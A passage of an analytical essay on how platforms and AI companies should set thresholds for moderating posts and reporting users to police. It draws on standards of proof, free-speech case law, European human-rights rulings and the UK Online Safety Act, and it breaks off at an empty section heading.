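A low error rate can still harm many people when a company acts often. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the CyberTipline, the American reporting system for suspected child sexual exploitation, between January and June 2026. If 0.1% of those reports were mistaken, about 127 cast suspicion on someone innocent, and if 1% were, about 1,266 did. A correct report may get a child away from an abuser, so it can be right to accept some mistaken ones, especially if investigators check the facts before they go to a suspect's home.

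### How the public weighs the errors

Most Americans do not share Blackstone's view that convicting an innocent person is much worse than acquitting a guilty one. In *Error Aversions and Due Process* (2023), Garrett and Mitchell report national surveys of more than 12,000 people, in which a majority considered the two errors equally bad and a sizeable minority thought acquitting the guilty was worse. College students also seem largely indifferent between the two errors, according to an abstract by Nicholas Scurich in the American Judges Association's *Better to Let a Guilty Man Go Free?* (2015).

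Taken literally, equal weights give a threshold of 0.5, so a criminal court would convict on evidence just strong enough to win a civil lawsuit. Many respondents would probably reject that. People can call both errors terrible without having thought about how many of one they would accept to avoid the other.

In *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, Kozyreva and colleagues (2023) studied moderation decisions with a conjoint experiment, a survey that varies the details of invented cases to find out which details change people's answers. The 2,564 respondents decided whether to remove posts about election denial, Holocaust denial, climate change denial and opposition to vaccines, and whether to punish the accounts that posted them. Despite significant political differences, most respondents preferred stopping harmful misinformation to protecting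 free speech. They were more willing to remove posts and suspend accounts when the consequences were severe or the person had posted misinformation before.

These answers are more useful for estimating the harm of a false negative than the harm of a false positive. The posts were misinformation, so respondents were deciding whether a harmful post should stay up, not how many harmless posts they would accept being wrongly removed along with it. Someone could want every post denying the Holocaust removed and still want the platform to be very sure that a post is denial and not, say, a history teacher quoting a denier.

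A platform could ask about that directly. It could show people a batch of posts that all look equally suspicious, tell them how many are real threats and how many are jokes, and ask whether to remove the whole batch or leave it up. Someone who would remove a batch of four threats and one joke, but leave up a batch of three threats and one joke, considers removing a joke between three and four times as bad as leaving up a threat.

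With this question, people can also consider the good of correct decisions when they decide what to do with a batch of posts, without putting a number on it. Comparing only the two errors leaves that good out, even though it affects the threshold. *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (Jellema, 2025) describes proposals, compiled by Laudan and Saunders, that all treat a false conviction as ten times as bad as a false acquittal. Their standards run from 55% to 95% because they value correct verdicts differently.

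### Laudan's two risks

Laudan's argument against Blackstone puts the risks from wrongful conviction and wrongful acquittal on the same person, whereas surveys usually present the two errors as happening to different people. An innocent person runs a small risk of being wrongly convicted and also a risk of being attacked by an offender whom a court wrongly acquitted. A higher standard of proof makes a wrongful conviction less likely but an attack more likely, so even an innocent person who thinks only of their own safety has a reason not to want the standard as high as possible.

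In a hypothetical city with 100,000 innocent residents, courts using a high standard of proof wrongly convict 5 of them a year, and wrongly acquitted offenders attack 60. A lower standard doubles the wrongful convictions to 10 and halves the attacks to 30. A resident's yearly chance of suffering either harm falls from 65 to 40 in 100,000. This favours the lower standard if the two harms are equally bad, but if a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as an attack, the total harm rises from 110 units to 130. The lower standard is better only if a wrongful conviction is less than six times as bad as an attack. Future victims belong in the calculation, as Laudan says, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give each harm.

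The argument also depends on how many guilty people courts acquit. Laudan (2015), in *When the ‘Not-Guilty’ Falsely Pass for Innocent*, estimated this for violent crimes from data that others had collected for different purposes, and conceded that the results were imprecise. Dei Vecchi, in *Laudan’s Error. Reasonable Doubt and Acquittals of Guilty People*, accepts that the true figure might be as high as Laudan thought, but finds no adequate argument for that figure or for blaming it on the standard of proof. Dei Vecchi also finds the blame inconsistent with Laudan's long-standing complaint that "beyond reasonable doubt" is so vague that it measures jurors' confidence instead of the evidence. If it is that vague, it is hard to see how anyone could know how many acquittals it causes. Jellema adds that, on Laudan's own account, other rules that favour defendants, such as those on what evidence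 a court may hear, also increase false acquittals, so changing those rules might help more than lowering the standard.

There is also a moral reply, which is that many people hold a state more responsible for harm it inflicts, such as convicting an innocent person, than for harm it fails to prevent, such as a criminal's attack. This reply is weaker when a platform recommends an abusive post to thousands of readers, because the platform is then helping to cause the harm, and stronger when the platform only delivers a private message.

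Averages can also hide who bears each risk. If nearly all the attacks happen in one district and nearly all the wrongful convictions in another, a lower total does not make everyone safer. The same is true of a platform where comedians suffer most of the false positives and councillors most of the false negatives. But a platform can measure both risks much better than Laudan could, by sampling its users and checking how many of their innocent posts the system flagged and how much abuse reached them because the system missed it.

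### Whose weights should count

Suppose the comedians say a false positive is ten times as bad as a false negative, and the councillors say it is half as bad. The comedians' ratio gives a threshold of 0.91 and the councillors' gives 0.33.

If the platform averages the two groups' answers, whoever words the question could decide the outcome. The average of 10 and 0.5 is 5.25, which gives a threshold of 0.84. If the platform had instead asked how many times worse a false negative is than a false positive, the same people would have answered 0.1 and 2, which average to 1.05 and give a threshold of 0.49. Multiplying the two original ratios and taking the square root gives about 2.2, and the threshold is 0.69 under either wording. Each group can still pull the result its way by exaggerating.

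A ratio of harms combines how bad each loss is with how much of one loss justifies the other, and it is better to judge these separately. Speakers know best what losing a post or an account does to them, and targets know best what receiving abuse is like, so each group should describe its own losses. Neither group should make the second judgment alone, and neither should the company, which may care more about advertisers or staff costs than about either group.

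One way to make that comparison fairly is to ask people to choose without knowing which position they will occupy, which the philosopher John Rawls called choosing behind a veil of ignorance. Scurich's study applied the idea to Blackstone's ratio. Someone who might turn out to be the comedian or the councillor has to take both losses seriously. People can still disagree. If one user in a thousand receives most of the abuse, a person who goes by averages may give that abuse little weight, while a more cautious person will worry mainly about ending up as that user. Caution seems right when abuse could drive people out of their jobs or put them in danger, because other users' enjoyment of a few more jokes does not make up for that.

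A panel of speakers, targets and other users could hear from both groups and then answer the questions about batches of posts. The platform could publish the range of their answers. Sometimes the disagreement won't matter, because most of the range will lead to the same decisions. Courts have special reasons to protect speakers, which may justify moving the threshold further in speakers' favour.

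### A separate threshold for each action

Once a platform has weighed the harms for one action, it can repeat the exercise for the others. The figures below are invented.

| Action | Harm if wrong | Good if right | Threshold against doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label the post | 1 | 4 | 0.20 |
| Remove the post | 10 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Close the account | 60 | 15 | 0.80 |

The last column comes from the usual formula, the harm divided by the sum of harm and good. Closing every account with a post above 0.80 would be a mistake, because at that score closing the account is only as good as doing nothing, and the platform has better options. For a post with probability p of breaking the rule, the expected benefit of removal is 10p − 10(1 − p), and the same calculation applies to the other actions. The next table gives the results, with the best action in bold.

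| Probability of a violation | Label | Remove | Close the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | **0.5** | −4 | −37.5 |
| 0.55 | **1.75** | 1 | −18.75 |
| 0.70 | 2.5 | **4** | −7.5 |
| 0.85 | 3.25 | **7** | 3.75 |
| 0.95 | 3.75 | 9 | **11.25** |

At a 0.55 probability of a violation, removing the post is better than doing nothing, but labelling it is better still, so having a milder option raises the threshold for a harsher one. The platform finds each threshold by comparing the harsher action's extra harm with its extra good. Removal does 9 more units of harm than a label if the post is innocent and 6 more units of good if it is not, so removal becomes the better choice at 9/(9 + 6), or 0.60. Closing the account does 50 more units of harm than removal and only 5 more of good, so it becomes better at 50/(50 + 5), or about 0.91. The label is therefore best from 0.20 to 0.60, removal from 0.60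 to 0.91, and closure above that.

A more effective label would raise the threshold for removal further. If a warning screen did 9 units of good, almost as much as removal, the platform should prefer the screen up to a probability of 0.90 and remove posts only between 0.90 and 0.91. A label that publicly accused people of breaking the rules and did 6 units of harm to an innocent speaker would be useless, because it would beat doing nothing only above 0.60, where removal is already better. The wording matters because, for a post with a 30% chance of being false, "check this claim against other sources" is reasonable advice, while "this post is false" would be wrong seven times out of ten.

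Criminal law also has graduated penalties, although officially a court either convicts and imposes the whole punishment or acquits and imposes none. *Convicting with Reasonable Doubt* (Teichman, 2017) argues that the law softens this choice through lesser offences that are easier to prove and carry lighter penalties. Someone caught planning a crime may be guilty only of a preparatory offence, while stronger evidence may support a conviction for an attempt or the completed crime. Penalties end up roughly in proportion to the probability that the defendant deserves them, even though the official standard is still proof beyond reasonable doubt.

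An obvious objection is that partial proof of guilt doesn't justify partial punishment, because a guilty person deserves the full punishment and an innocent person deserves none. This objection applies when a platform isn't sure enough to close an account and suspends the user for a week as a punishment instead. It doesn't apply to hiding a doubtful post for an hour while someone checks it, which the platform might do even if it thought the speaker had made an honest mistake.

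The example uses one probability for all three actions, which is too simple for closing accounts. Closing an account helps mostly by preventing future violations, and a single post, even one that clearly breaks the rules, is weak evidence of what someone will post later. A platform should use the account's history to estimate how likely its owner is to keep breaking the rules. The respondents in the misinformation experiment may have reasoned similarly when they treated repeat offenders more harshly.

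### Reporting someone to the police

When a company reports someone to the police, it loses control over what happens next. The reason to call the police is that someone may soon get hurt, so the company has to estimate how likely that is, while a score gives only the probability that a post breaks a rule. A message threatening to burn down an office almost certainly breaks the rules, yet the chance that its author will start a fire may be below 1%.

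Courts face the same difficulty when they restrict people's freedom because of what they might do. Jellema explains how the formula can set a standard of proof for future crimes as well as past ones, and cites a definition of risk that makes the estimate more precise. Risk, on this definition, is the probability that a person will commit a particular kind of offence within a set period if nobody intervenes. For a platform, that might be the chance that a user will seriously injure someone in the next 30 days if nobody steps in.

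Suppose a police visit to a harmless person does 1 unit of harm and an attack does 1,000, and the police would prevent one in ten of the attacks that companies warn them about. A correct report then prevents 100 units of harm on average, and the threshold for reporting is 1/101, or about 1%. If one in ten of the harmless people also ends up in custody, which does another 200 units of harm, the average harm of a mistaken report rises to 21 units and the threshold to about 17%. A company can't set this threshold sensibly without knowing how the police usually respond.

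Even a 1% threshold is hard for an automated system to meet. If 100 out of 100 million users are planning an attack, a system that flags 90 of them and only 0.1% of everyone else will flag about 100,000 harmless people. Fewer than one in a thousand flagged people would be dangerous, so reviewers have to find much stronger evidence to justify a report.

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Five of them were students, according to Grenada Chronicle's *The chatbot murder guide* (2026), first published by Al Jazeera. OpenAI had closed the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police, as O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, confirmed in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system had detected the account and human reviewers had examined it, but they did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that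 the company required for a report. Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that about a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the authorities.

*More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) quotes OpenAI's earlier criterion as an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". O'Leary wrote that the company had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, it would report the same account. The general wording hardly changed. *Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, 2026), published in April, still refers to "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The change is mostly in the evidence that reviewers look for. Similarly, a prosecutor who no longer has to prove intent wins more cases under the same standard of proof.

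One case can't show whether the old criterion was too strict, even when people died, because an attack that had a 2% chance of happening still had only a 2% chance if it later happened. With the invented figures above, 2% would justify a report if a mistake led only to a police visit, but not if one in ten harmless people ended up in custody. The case is better evidence against relying on account closure, because the attacker also used a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI found only after the name became public. Closing an account may keep someone off a product for a while but do little to protect anyone else.

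British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026. The case centres on a duty to warn that no court has ever applied to an AI company, according to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026). Jeong (2026), a lawyer writing in the South Korean column *AI & LAW*, points out that nobody has yet proved that a report would have prevented the attack. Jeong also says that, paradoxically, a company that looks for dangerous conversations may take on more legal responsibility than one that never looks.

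Mistaken reports are hard to count because it is often unclear which ones were mistaken. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a user to the San Francisco police over apparent threats against its chief executive. The man told a newspaper that he was joking, and the police neither detained nor charged him, Grenada Chronicle reports. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a Brazilian farmer spent 54 days in custody after OpenAI passed information about him to the FBI. He had allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and complains that investigators received only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, they could not see whether he was, for example, taking part in a story.

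People who never planned violence may also change what they write. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, told Al Jazeera that current models cannot reliably distinguish hypothetical conversations from dangerous ones, and that a low threshold could catch novelists and students of dangerous pathogens. Someone with violent thoughts may stop mentioning them to a chatbot that could have encouraged them to get help. OpenAI has said that reporting users too often could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced. The law firm Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* notes this while criticising the company's decision.

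Jellema notes that some legal systems require both a high enough probability of a future crime and enough confidence in that probability. A 15% estimate from a psychologist who has read months of conversations may deserve more trust than a 15% score from a classifier. Attacks are so rare that a company will struggle to check whether the classifier's scores are calibrated. That is a good reason to have people investigate before anyone calls the police, but not to wait when the danger seems immediate, because demanding great confidence every time would leave the potential victims to bear the risk.

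Companies also have milder options than a police report. OpenAI can end a conversation that keeps returning to violence, Rijo reports, and in July 2026 it said it would notify parents with linked accounts when their children broke its rules on violence (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*). As with labels and removals, these options justify a higher threshold for a police report only if they prevent some of the harm that a report would prevent. Telling a parent may be enough for a teenager who is angry at a classmate, but ending the chat will do little to stop an adult who already has a gun and a plan.

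OpenAI made more than 200 reports to law enforcement between July and September 2026. It did not disclose how many led to arrests or charges, Rijo notes, so outsiders cannot tell whether its threshold is too low. Even if most reports led to no arrest or charge, the threshold could still be right. If 200 reports each concerned someone with a 1% chance of attacking, about two of those people would be dangerous and 198 would not, but with a threshold of 1%, the company would still have been right to make all 200 reports. OpenAI should not decide alone whether 198 police visits to people who are not dangerous are acceptable. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, has called for a national threshold, Fortune reports.

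## How courts divide the risk of error when speech is at stake

When a case turns on what someone said or wrote, American courts accept a higher risk of leaving harmful speech unpunished to lower the risk of punishing lawful speech. They have built that preference into rules about who must prove what. These rules come from the First Amendment, which restricts the government and not private companies, so a platform doesn't have to follow them. The judges' reasons can still help a platform decide how much worse a false positive is than a false negative.

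### Making speakers prove their innocence

In 1954 California added an oath to the form veterans used to claim a property-tax exemption. They had to swear that they did not advocate overthrowing the government by force or supporting a foreign government in a war against the United States. Lawrence Speiser and other veterans crossed the oath out, and local officials denied them the exemption. In *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court assumed that California could deny the exemption to people whose advocacy was a crime, but it struck down the procedure the state used to identify them.

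A tax official could refuse the exemption on poor information or none, even if the veteran had signed. The veteran then had the burdens of production and persuasion, first before the official and later in court. Justice William Brennan wrote that every trial has "a margin of error", which the law reduces for criminal defendants by making the prosecution prove its case. He thought speakers needed similar protection because people who must prove that their words are lawful will "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" and avoid saying many things that are legal.

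The oath was also a poor way to find revolutionaries. Justice William Douglas, agreeing with the result, quoted Alexander Hamilton's 1784 complaint that such oaths trouble honest people and reward perjury. A platform would have the same problem if it restored any post whose author ticked a box saying "this was a joke".

### Doubtful facts about officials and private people

In March 1960 the New York Times printed a full-page advertisement asking for money to defend Martin Luther King Jr. It contained several errors, including claims that police had arrested King seven times, when they had arrested him four times, and that a college dining hall was padlocked to starve protesting students, which never happened. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner in charge of the police in Montgomery, Alabama, sued for libel, although the advertisement did not name him and only about 35 copies had reached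 his county. The judge told the jury to presume that the statements were false and malicious, and the jury awarded Sullivan $500,000.

The Supreme Court reversed in *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964). Alabama let a newspaper defend itself by proving that its statements were true, but the Court thought this inadequate, because critics may keep quiet about things they correctly believe if they doubt they can prove them or fear the expense. The advertisement in the case cost about $4,800. A newspaper that expected even a 1% chance of losing the $500,000 at stake would do better to turn the advertisement away, because its expected loss would be $5,000.

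Under the new rule, an official suing over criticism of their official conduct must prove "actual malice" with "convincing clarity", which later judges treated as the clear and convincing standard. Actual malice means the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. Many honest mistakes about officials therefore go unpunished, even when no one disputes the error.

In *Philadelphia Newspapers, Inc. v. Hepps* (1986), the Philadelphia Inquirer had reported that a chain of drinks and snack stores belonging to Maurice Hepps, a private businessman, had links to organised crime. Pennsylvania law presumed that damaging statements were false, so the newspaper had to prove them true. The Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that Hepps had to prove them false instead. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor admitted that some people would lose their cases even though the stories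 about them were false. Under the old rule, however, some newspapers would lose even though their stories were true. When the scales are evenly balanced, she thought, the Constitution "requires us to tip them in favor of protecting true speech".

O'Connor said that a court cannot know how many of these doubtful statements are true. Justice John Paul Stevens replied in dissent that it can make a reasonable guess. A private plaintiff also has to prove that the publisher was careless or worse, and careless publishers presumably get more facts wrong. So even when the evidence about a statement is evenly balanced, the publisher's carelessness makes it more likely to be false. Stevens also worried about claims that nobody could disprove because records had vanished or witnesses had died. Hepps had a further handicap because state law allowed the newspaper to keep its sources secret.

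A platform can partly settle this disagreement for its own posts by having reviewers check a sample of the doubtful ones. But reviewers will not find out whether a shopkeeper met a gangster twenty years ago, so for claims like that the platform still has to decide which side loses when the truth is unknown.

The Court's protection for speakers also depends on whom they attack and why.

| Person attacked | Subject | What the plaintiff must prove |
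|---|---|---|
| Public official or public figure | Public concern | The statement is false, and the speaker acted with actual malice |
| Private person | Public concern | The statement is false, and the publisher was at least careless |
| Private person | Private matter | The Constitution may require little change to ordinary libel law |

The Court drew this distinction because public figures can more easily reply through the media and private people have not chosen public life. A platform could likewise require a higher score to remove an accusation against a mayor than one against the mayor's neighbour. The first reason is weaker online, where a private person can reply as easily as a mayor, though usually to far fewer people.

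### Threats and what the speaker understood

Billy Counterman sent a Colorado musician hundreds of Facebook messages over two years, including one that ended with "Die". He kept opening new accounts as she blocked the old ones. Colorado prosecuted him under a law against repeated messages that cause serious emotional distress and would distress a reasonable person. FIRE, a free-speech organisation that filed a brief in the case, reports in *Counterman v. Colorado* that he denied meaning any threat, but the judge told the jury that his state of mind was irrelevant.

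In 2023 the Supreme Court held that the state must show that a speaker had some understanding that the words were threatening. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Counterman v. Colorado* quotes Justice Elena Kagan's reasoning that people who fear a legal mistake or the cost of a trial may "swallow words that are in fact not true threats". The Court chose recklessness as the test, so prosecutors must prove that the speaker consciously ignored a substantial risk that others would take the words as a threat of violence, but need not prove that the speaker wanted to frighten anyone. According to the UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium*, the Court accepted that some real threats would become harder to prosecute.

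The recklessness standard was a compromise. If the state had to prove that speakers intended to threaten someone, people who spoke in anger or joked clumsily would be less likely to be convicted, but so would stalkers who sincerely believe that their victims welcome their messages.

This rule makes more sense for punishing people than for removing posts. The musician would have been just as frightened if Counterman had not realized how his messages sounded, and removing them would have helped her just as much. A platform therefore has little reason to leave up a frightening message because its author may not have realized how it sounded. It has more reason to consider that possibility before it closes an account, since a warning might be enough for someone who made an honest mistake.

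### The chilling effect as a theory of errors

The best-known theory of the chilling effect on speech comes from the legal scholar Frederick Schauer's *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978). Schauer argued that because courts make mistakes and people know it, a law that punishes some speech will also frighten some people out of speech that is lawful. Other laws deter innocent conduct too, so his case for giving speech special protection also depends on a value judgment that wrongly restricting speech is worse than wrongly protecting it. If that judgment is right, courts should prefer rules that produce more mistakes in favour of speakers, even if the total number of mistakes rises.

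This is Blackstone's reasoning about criminal trials applied to speech. In the terms used here, Schauer argues for a cost ratio above 1. Neither he nor the courts say how far above 1 it should be.

One argument for the value judgment is that silence also harms listeners. In *Sullivan*, the Court recalled an earlier case about a law that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they did not know what the books contained. A careful bookseller would sell only books they had inspected, and customers would lose access to many lawful ones. The Court called this censorship "hardly less virulent for being privately administered". The same could happen if a government fined platforms heavily for every unlawful post but never for removing a lawful one. A platform earns very little from a single post, so it would remove anything doubtful.

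The argument is weaker when the speech itself silences people. The musician in Counterman's case cancelled some of her performances. Women who leave politics after constant threats also stop saying things the public might want to hear. If a higher threshold encourages ten people to post more freely but drives one councillor out of public life, the net effect on speech is unclear, even without counting the councillor's fear. A Harvard Law Review comment, *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), calls the courts' understanding of chilling effects "limited and narrow". One limitation is that judges in these cases paid less attention to the fear speakers might cause each other than to the fear the law might cause them.

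### Three ways to tilt a decision

Courts can favour speakers by raising the standard of proof, by giving the other side the burden of persuasion, or by changing the substantive rule that defines which speech is unlawful. To compare these methods, suppose 100 people sue newspapers for libel and the juries are well calibrated.

| Jury's confidence that the statement is false | Suits | Actually false | Actually true |
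|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | 27 | 3 |
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 20% | 30 | 6 | 24 |

Under the old Pennsylvania rule, the newspaper has to show that its statement is more likely true than not, so it loses every suit in the top three rows. The next table adds the changes one at a time. "Clear and convincing" means 75% here, and plaintiffs can prove actual malice in ten of the top-row suits, all ten over false statements.

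| Rule | True statements punished | False statements unpunished |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper must prove truth | 21 | 6 |
| Plaintiff must prove falsity | 11 | 16 |
| Plaintiff must prove falsity clearly and convincingly | 3 | 28 |
| Plaintiff must also prove actual malice | 0 | 45 |

Moving the burden of proof to the plaintiff changes the outcome only in the 20 suits where the evidence is balanced. It spares ten true statements and lets ten false ones go unpunished, which is worthwhile if punishing a true statement is even slightly worse than leaving a false one unpunished. Raising the standard of proof spares eight more true statements but leaves twelve more false ones unpunished, so it is worthwhile only if punishing a true statement is at least one and a half times as bad as leaving a false one unpunished.

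Who bears the burden of proof matters much more when the standard is high. If the plaintiff must prove falsity to a 75% standard, the newspaper loses only when the jury is more than 75% sure that the story is false. If the newspaper must prove truth to the same standard, it loses whenever the jury thinks there is more than a 25% chance that the story is false. A platform's threshold sets both the standard and the burden with a single number. A platform that flags posts at 0.25 is in effect making speakers prove their innocence to a 75% standard, perhaps without realizing it.

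Changing the substantive rule is different because it changes what counts as a mistake. Under the actual malice rule, many of the 45 unpunished false statements are honest errors, which the law now permits when the subject is an official. The people they concern may still lose friends or jobs. Similarly, if a platform narrows its ban on threats to "credible threats", its false negatives may fall because posts it used to miss no longer break the rule. Councillors would still receive the same messages. When a platform reports fewer errors, it should say whether it has changed the rule.

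Radford (1988) points out in *Statistical Error and Legal Error* that a stricter standard of proof may not help innocent people if penalties rise at the same time. A legal system can deter people about equally well by convicting many and punishing them lightly or by convicting few and punishing them heavily. Suppose a platform cuts its wrongful suspensions from 1,000 to 500 but lengthens them from one week to two. Innocent users still lose 1,000 weeks in total, and each person affected suffers more.

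### Balancing rights in Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights applies the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression in Article 10 but allows restrictions that are necessary to protect the reputation or rights of others. Article 8 protects private life, which the court takes to include reputation. Judges usually give the two rights equal respect and weigh them on the facts of each case, instead of starting with a strong preference for the speaker.

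In *Delfi v. Estonia* (2015), the Estonian news site Delfi had published an article about a ferry company. About 20 of the 185 comments below it threatened or insulted the company's main shareholder. Delfi had a filter for obscene words and a button for reporting comments, and it removed the offending comments on the day his lawyers complained, about six weeks after they were posted. The Estonian courts ordered Delfi to pay him roughly €320, and the European Court of Human Rights ruled by fifteen votes to two that this did not violate free expression. It held that a large commercial site could be liable for failing to remove clearly unlawful hate speech and threats promptly, even before anyone complained. The two dissenting judges feared that websites would protect themselves by censoring their users.

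*Sanchez v. France* (2023) extended this approach to an individual. Julien Sanchez, a far-right candidate for parliament, left up hostile comments about Muslims that other people had written on his public Facebook wall. The French courts convicted and fined him, and the Strasbourg court upheld the conviction by thirteen votes to four. The judges thought a politician using his page in an election campaign had to take some responsibility for what others wrote there.

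In both cases the court saw the comments as clearly unlawful. A platform that gives such posts a score of 0.99 will flag them even if it treats wrongly flagging a lawful post as up to 99 times as bad as missing an unlawful one. The choice between the two approaches matters more for posts with middling scores. In 2016, the Strasbourg court ruled that holding websites liable for comments about a Hungarian property company violated freedom of expression. The comments were vulgar but did not threaten anyone or incite hatred. European judges also worry about silencing people, but they are more willing to consider the harm to the target.

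### How much of this applies to a platform

Wrongful removals and missed abuse both increase when a company judges millions of posts a day, so scale alone doesn't give Brennan's concern about the margin of error more weight. The better argument for favouring speakers is that a classifier repeats its mistakes. A jury that misunderstands a local joke punishes one newspaper, while a classifier that mislabels the joke may flag everyone who tells it. However, the same classifier may also miss every attack that uses a new insult.

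Some speakers have a stronger claim to protection on a large platform because they can't reach their audience elsewhere. A distributor whose film the Maryland censors had banned could still show it in most of the country, but a local campaigner whose audience is all on one platform has no comparable alternative. A hobby forum with 200 members can therefore tolerate wrongful bans in a larger share of its decisions than a platform most of the country uses. The platform's dominance matters less for targets of abuse if they can block one abuser and stay, but a target facing hundreds of abusers may also have nowhere else to go.

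The best reason to favour speakers is that platforms can silence them without anyone noticing. Sullivan's $500,000 judgment against the New York Times was public, and the newspaper could appeal. If a platform quietly shows a post to fewer people, the author may think nobody found it interesting. People who receive abuse usually know about it and can report it, so a platform that wrongly leaves abuse up may correct the mistake within a day. A wrongly hidden post could stay hidden for good. If both errors do one unit of harm a day, and the platform fixes a missed insult after one day but a hidden post only after ten, hiding the post does ten times as much harm. The platform can reduce that difference by telling authors when it hides their posts, instead of raising its threshold.

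Platforms also have free-speech rights. In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws that limited how large platforms could moderate content and required them to give users reasons for removing or altering posts, as Justia's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024) explains. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not properly analysed everything the laws covered. But in its majority opinion, the Court said that the First Amendment offers protection when a company compiles other people's speech into its own expressive product and the government orders it to include messages it would rather leave out. The right has limits. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court once allowed a state to make a shopping centre admit students handing out pamphlets.

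*Moody* makes it harder for an American government to dictate a platform's threshold, but it doesn't settle which threshold the platform should choose. In *Free Speech Versus the First Amendment* (2023), the law professor Jack Balkin argues that companies will use the First Amendment to resist regulation, including regulation meant to protect users' speech. He expects companies to benefit more than users when their interests conflict. A false positive is a post that a company's own rules allow, so removing it doesn't express the company's values. The company's wish to exclude certain messages therefore explains its rules much better than its errors. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in *Moody* whether any human has made the kind of expressive choice that the Constitution protects when a company lets a language model decide what counts as hateful.

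Another objection to copying the courts is that removing a post isn't a punishment. The objection is weaker when a platform closes the account of someone who earns a living there. California's lawyers argued in *Speiser* that the tax exemption was only a privilege, and the Court replied that denying it deterred speech as much as a fine would. The constitutional rule doesn't bind platforms, but the Court's point about deterrence applies to them.

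A platform also should not copy the low weight that American courts sometimes give to the targets of speech. Stevens accused his colleagues of giving no weight to protecting a private person's good name. The courts' restraint is easier to defend because, although they can award damages, they usually act long after the harm, whereas a platform can stop a threat before the target reads it. A platform might therefore reasonably adopt the courts' strong preference for speakers when people criticise officials or when it is about to close an account, and use a cost ratio much nearer to 1 when it removes abuse aimed at a private person.

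### Filtering before publication

American judges are especially suspicious of prior restraint, stopping speech before it reaches an audience instead of punishing it afterwards. Maryland, for example, required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed *Revenge at Daybreak* at his Baltimore theatre without submitting it. The state admitted that the film would have received a licence, but convicted him anyway.

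In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court reversed a film exhibitor's conviction because Maryland's film censorship system put nearly all the risk of error on the exhibitor. The censorship board had no deadline, and if it rejected a film, the exhibitor had to go to court and prove that the film was lawful. The film could not be shown until then. In the only reported case that gives a timetable, the first court ruling took four months and final victory took six. The Court said that the censor must carry the burden of proof and must, within a short fixed period, either license the film or ask a court to ban it. That court must then decide promptly.

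Brennan, who wrote this opinion too, gave two reasons that also apply to moderation teams. People employed to censor may care less about free expression than an independent judge would, and an exhibitor may not have enough at stake in one film to fight a long case. Similarly, few users will take the time to appeal the removal of one joke. Maryland's highest court had overruled the censors in every reported case, but exhibitors probably appealed only when they expected to win, so those cases don't show that the censors were usually wrong. A platform that judges its filter only by the results of appeals would have the same problem.

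A filter that checks posts before publication resembles the Maryland board in that it examines everything, the company that runs it also writes the rules, and the speaker has to start any appeal. *Content Moderation Online* (Chiao and Harel, 2023) mentions another scholar's description of moderation as "a vast system of prior restraint". A filter is much faster than a board, and most innocent posts pass without any noticeable delay. But it is also much cheaper to run. Prosecutors have to choose which cases are worth their time, while a company can block a million more posts at almost no cost.

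Chiao and Harel imagine a button that painlessly prevents an assault. Almost anyone would press it to stop one man from punching another. But Canadian law defines assault broadly enough to cover an unwanted pat on the back, so a button that prevented every assault would also prevent a good deal of harmless affection. They conclude that prevention works best for precisely defined, very harmful acts that nearly everyone agrees are wrong. By that standard, filtering is well suited to copies of a known massacre video but not to "hateful" jokes. They add that breaking a rule can usefully make people reconsider whether the rule is good, which is harder when nobody sees the posts it forbids.

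The *Freedman* rule allowed a brief restraint while a court decided, and a platform can similarly hold a doubtful post until a person checks it. The right threshold for holding posts depends on how long the check takes. Suppose an hour's delay does 0.2 units of harm to an innocent speaker, because nearly all the audience will still see the post later, while an hour of exposure to a threat does 2 units of harm to its target. The threshold is then 0.2/2.2, or about 9%. If the check takes three weeks, the innocent post may be worthless by the time it appears, which does 10 units of harm. If three weeks of exposure to the threat also does 10 units, the threshold rises to 50%.

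Some posts lose their value much sooner. For a comment on a live election debate, an hour's delay may do the full 10 units of harm, while an hour of exposure to abuse still does only 2. The platform should then hold a comment only if it is more than 83% likely to break a rule.

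## How sure current laws require platforms to be

A platform can choose the threshold for its own rules, but many countries also require it to remove posts that break the law. These laws usually describe what the platform must believe, or what someone must send it, before it has to act, rather than giving a numerical threshold. The platform must act in the UK when it has reasonable grounds to think a post is illegal, in the EU mainly when the post is easy to recognise as illegal, and under some American laws when it receives a properly completed request.

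### Reasonable grounds in the UK

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to take down illegal posts swiftly once they know about them. Under section 192, a platform must treat a post as illegal if it has "reasonable grounds to infer" that every element of a criminal offence is present, including the required state of mind, and no reasonable grounds to infer that a defence would succeed.

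Ofcom, the communications regulator, explains the test in its *Illegal Content Judgements Guidance* (2026), now in version 3.0. It says the standard is lower than "beyond reasonable doubt", but that another person's mere suspicion of a crime is not enough. Neither the Act nor the guidance gives a percentage or requires illegality to be more likely than not. Among American standards of proof, anything from probable cause to clear and convincing evidence would fit this description.

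### One message, three questions

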